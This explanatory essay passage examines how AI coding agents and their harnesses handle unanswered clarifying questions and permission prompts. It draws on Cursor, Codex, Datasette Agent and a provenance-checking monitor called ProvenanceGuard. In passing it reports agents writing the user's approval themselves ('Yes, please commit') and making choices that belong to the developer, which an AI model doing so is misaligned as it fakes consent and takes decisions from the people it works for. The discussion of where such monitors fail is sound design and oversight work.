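Too many dialogs also make users careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% rejected a dangerous command planted among the prompts. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for fewer prompts.

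But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may simply be wrong more often than single commands, but the figure suggests that people do read a dialog when it contains a real choice. Agents should therefore use the block for choices like the login design, not for every routine step.

### Reporting why no answer came

When a question closes without an answer, the message sent to the model needs to include the reason. The Cursor user who had complained about the question timer ran new tests after staff said they had removed it. He left one dialog untouched, typed part of an answer into another, and selected an option in a third without submitting it. All three timed out, but each time the agent received "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The thread, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, ends with staff passing the cases to engineers.

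Cursor has also treated unanswered requests as refusals. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user who wanted to review the work first asked for Plan mode in the prompt, switched to another task, and came back to find the agent saying the user had rejected it. Staff explained that requests to change mode expire after 15 seconds, and that if Cursor is in the background at that point, the agent is told that the user rejected the change.

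A harness could avoid these errors by reporting each event separately:

| What happened | What the harness reports | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user submitted a choice | The choice | Follow it |
| The user pressed Skip | The user saw the question and left it to the agent | Choose, and mention the choice in the summary |
| Time ran out | No answer, and how long the question was open | Do work that doesn't depend on the answer, then leave the choice open unless the user has allowed a default |
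| The connection dropped | The question closed because of a fault | Ask again |
| Nobody can answer in this run | No user is available | Follow any rule set in advance, or report what is missing |

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run Codex, partly keeps the decision with the user. According to its documentation, a tool call that times out goes back to Codex as a failed call, not as an answer. OpenClaw also gives a question tool 30 seconds more than the question's own time limit, so the question can time out and the outcome can be reported before a more general timer ends the call.

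The application that displays the question also needs to distinguish answered questions from those that closed without an answer. According to an April 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex documentation, Codex sends the same "resolved" notification whether the user answered or the question closed because the turn ended or somebody interrupted it. An application that logged every resolved question as answered would therefore create a false record. It can avoid this by checking whether it sent Codex an answer.

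The harness also needs to handle answers that arrive after the timeout. Cursor ignored them and held new messages in a queue until the user pressed Stop. A harness could instead close the dialog and mark it as expired, or deliver the late answer as a new message. The second option lets the agent use what the user wrote, although it may have to undo work.

Distinct messages are a cheap remedy. They don't interrupt the user, and they add only a few cases for engineers to build and test.

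### Storing the question

A question can also get lost if the program that asked it stops. Datasette Agent, which lets people work with a database through chat, avoids this by storing questions in Datasette's internal database, so they survive a server restart. According to the release notes (Willison, 2026), a tool can call a function named ask_user, which suspends the agent's turn and shows the question as a form.

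After the user answers, Datasette Agent runs the tool again from the beginning and supplies the saved answer when the tool reaches the question. If a tool creates a new table and then asks whether to copy the old customers into it, it will try to create the table a second time when it restarts. Willison therefore advises programmers to have a tool ask its questions before it changes anything.

In the Agent SDK, a hook can return the decision "defer" when Claude calls a tool, which lets the program save its session and shut down. A developer could then answer the login question the next morning without keeping the program running all night.

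Storing questions might also have prevented Cursor's false skips, if a dropped connection was the cause. After reconnecting, Cursor could have reloaded the saved question and kept waiting for an answer.

These designs add complexity. Somebody may have changed the code while the question was open, so the agent should read the relevant files again before it acts on the answer. The designs are also harder to apply to agents that work for other agents. For example, Anthropic doesn't currently offer AskUserQuestion to subagents, which Claude starts to do part of a job. A subagent that needs the developer's preference has to return the question to the main agent or guess.

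An auto-approve option can take the decision away from the user again. *datasette-agent 0.3a0* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool that shows the user each proposed change to a database and waits for approval. The same release added a command-line option, `--yes`, that approves every ask_user question. That is reasonable for a database the user doesn't mind losing. But users should be able to approve routine changes in advance and still answer other questions themselves, so the two need separate options.

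### Timers for some questions only

The safest default is no timer, which Anthropic settled on for Claude Code. Users who want a timer can turn it on, but it should be visible from the start. Yuguo (2026), a Cursor user whose agent kept moving on before he could choose, asked for a countdown that both the user and the model could see. The model could then consider the time limit when deciding what to ask. The timer should stop as soon as the user touches the dialog, since that shows the user is there.

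Without a timer, an agent may sit idle all night over a small choice. As the earlier calculation showed, no single time limit suits every question, so it makes sense to have different rules for different kinds:

| Kind of question | Example | If nobody answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | "May I delete the old user table?" | Treat it as a refusal | The deletion waits |
| Missing fact | "Which email service does the shop use?" | Look for the answer in the project, or leave that part unfinished | Part of the job waits |
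| Preference | "JWT or session cookies?" | Use a default only if the user has allowed it and the choice is easy to change | Some rework, or a stalled task |

If the agent asks for a fact it doesn't have, it still won't have that fact when a timer runs out. It makes sense for the agent to choose only when the question is about a preference. Even then, a decision about login is a poor one to leave to the agent because it is hard to change later.

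Mercer suggests dividing decisions by type of action instead. When the user is away, the agent may take the narrowest option for read-only research, but it must wait for the user's reply before any write, purchase, message to other people, deletion, or change of permission or scope. This rule is easier to enforce because the harness can often identify the type of action from the tool call. But writing any code counts as a write, so an overnight coding job could stop at the first question about style.

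Rules based on the kind of question would let more work continue, but someone has to classify each question. If the model does this, it could mislabel a request for permission as a question about preference and give it a timer. The harness can limit the harm from such errors by refusing a timer on any question that leads to a restricted action.

### Codex's asynchronous questions

Codex's asynchronous questions, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026, avoid some of the idle time by staying open while the agent works on something else. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to reorganise the code that handles logins and to update its documentation:

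1. Codex asks whether the documentation is for internal or public readers.
2. The question tool immediately returns "accepted", and Codex starts on the code, which is the same for both.
3. The developer answers "internal" when convenient.
4. Codex receives the answer in its next turn and writes the internal documentation.

If the developer takes 20 minutes to answer and the code takes 30, the question costs no time at all.

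The login for the web shop is different:

1. Codex asks "JWT or session cookies?" and the tool returns "accepted".
2. Codex lays out the login form, which both designs need.
3. The next step is to write the code that keeps users logged in, and it depends on the answer.
4. Codex should now end its turn and wait, but the harness doesn't make it do so.

If the model goes on to write JWT code at step 4, it answers its own question. The developer may already have replied, but the model only receives the reply in a later turn. If it never ends its current turn, it could build the wrong login while the right answer waits in the queue. The ordinary question tool avoids this by suspending the turn.

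*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* describes a terminal interface that shows waiting questions as a small counter, so they don't cover what the user is typing. The user can move between questions without losing drafts, and Codex sends an answer only when the user confirms it. If the connection drops, Codex keeps the drafts and disables the Submit and Skip controls until the conversation is available again. If the user skips a question, the agent receives no reply. This avoids a false answer, but the agent can't tell whether the user skipped the question or hasn't looked at it yet.

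OpenAI also had to correct GPT-6 Astra's instructions in September, telling the model to ask questions this way only when the tool is available. Otherwise, the model could carry on as if it had asked a question that Codex never displayed.

The feature has since reached ordinary users. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists improved formatting for asynchronous questions in version 0.166.0, released on 29 October.

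A new question shows a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. *Asynchronous TUI Questions* doesn't explain what happens if the countdown reaches zero. Users lose little if Codex only hides the question, but if it selects an answer, the 60-second timer is in effect back. A user can check with Mercer's two-file test by leaving the question closed until the countdown ends and then looking at what the agent received.

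Asynchronous questions also demand more of both the agent and the user. The agent has to identify which work depends on the answer, and if it gets this wrong, it has to redo some of that work. The user may return to several questions about code that has changed since the agent asked them.

### What a written rule can change

A user's own rule, such as Mercer's "Treat silence as no approval", helps only with some of the failures:

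| Failure | Can the rule help? |
|---|---|
| The model puts a timer on its question | Often, though the model may still include one |
| The model asks in plain text and keeps working | Often, but nothing enforces it |
| The harness accurately reports that nobody answered | Yes, unless another instruction tells the model to proceed |
| The model writes the user's reply itself | Rarely, because it takes the reply as real |
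| The harness reports a skip that never happened | No |
| The harness fills in the first option | No |

In the last two cases, the model's input doesn't show that the user was silent, so nothing in it prompts the model to apply a rule about silence.

People can put too much trust in such rules. One programmer described a client who dismissed a serious risk because he had "programmed" his agent not to take it. The client had only written one instruction in a large set of files that the agent was editing.

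Written rules are still worth having because they take a minute to write and work with any agent that reads them. They are most useful for preferences the software has no setting for, such as which choices the user wants to make personally. Their main drawback is that work can stall. Mercer accepts that an unattended task may pause forever and recommends setting harmless defaults before a long run.

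### Tracing an action back to the user's words

Another approach is to check each action for evidence that the user wanted it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a system called ProvenanceGuard that does this before the harness runs a tool call. Provenance is the record of where something came from. The system skips tools that only read information and puts the others through three checks:

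1. **The tool.** Does it suit the step the agent is working on? If the user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money fails.
2. **The inputs.** Can the system trace each one to the user's request or to an earlier tool result? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. The system doesn't check text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. **The interpretation.** Would a different action also pass the first two checks? If so, the request doesn't settle what to do, and the agent shouldn't choose by itself.

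The third check is the important one for clarifying questions. If Admissible(a) means that action a passes the first two checks, the full rule is

aligned(a) = Admissible(a) and there is no b ≢ a with Admissible(b)

where b ≢ a means that b is a genuinely different action. In the login example, the agent proposes to write JWT code. A language model that hasn't seen this proposal considers what the agent could do next, and finds that session cookies would fit the request equally well. The system blocks the edit, and the harness can ask the developer. She and colleagues hide the proposal so that the model doesn't simply find reasons to approve it.

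They tested the system on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, with 11 language models doing the checking. Most of the faulty runs from Agent-SafetyBench involved underspecified requests, while WorkBench had a broader mix of errors. The table compares ProvenanceGuard with a model that simply judges each action, and with a single prompt that covers all three checks:

| | Simple judge | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
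|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Faulty runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |
| Average cost per case | $0.003 | $0.006 | $0.011 |

The result on underspecified requests is strong, and even the weaker models missed fewer than 5% of the faulty runs. The figures for correct runs are less certain. The rise from 10.9% to 14.5% wasn't statistically significant, but that set had only 34 correct runs, too few to rule out a real increase. Some of WorkBench's "successful" runs may also have started from unclear requests, so stopping them may not always have been a mistake.

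ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 language model calls per case, which took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own machine. Those delays are short compared with waiting for a person, but they could add up when a coding agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn.

The system should also catch some invented replies. When Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" itself, the words came from neither the user nor a tool, so the system wouldn't count them as evidence. This works only if the harness passes on the user's real messages separately. A false answer from the question tool is harder to catch because the system accepts tool results as evidence. If an application returned "JWT" for an absent developer, the system would approve the JWT code.

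ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own description of the step it is working on. If the agent has already planned "add a JWT login", the system may check only whether the edit fits that plan. The recorded runs used in the tests contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them afterwards. A real agent's plans might be better or worse.

She and her colleagues didn't test the system on a coding agent, where the third check could be too strict. There are many ways to write almost any piece of code, so the system would have to treat two edits as equivalent if they differ only in a variable name, but not if one uses JWTs and the other session cookies. If it misjudged which edits were equivalent, it would either stop the agent constantly or let the agent make choices that belong to the developer.
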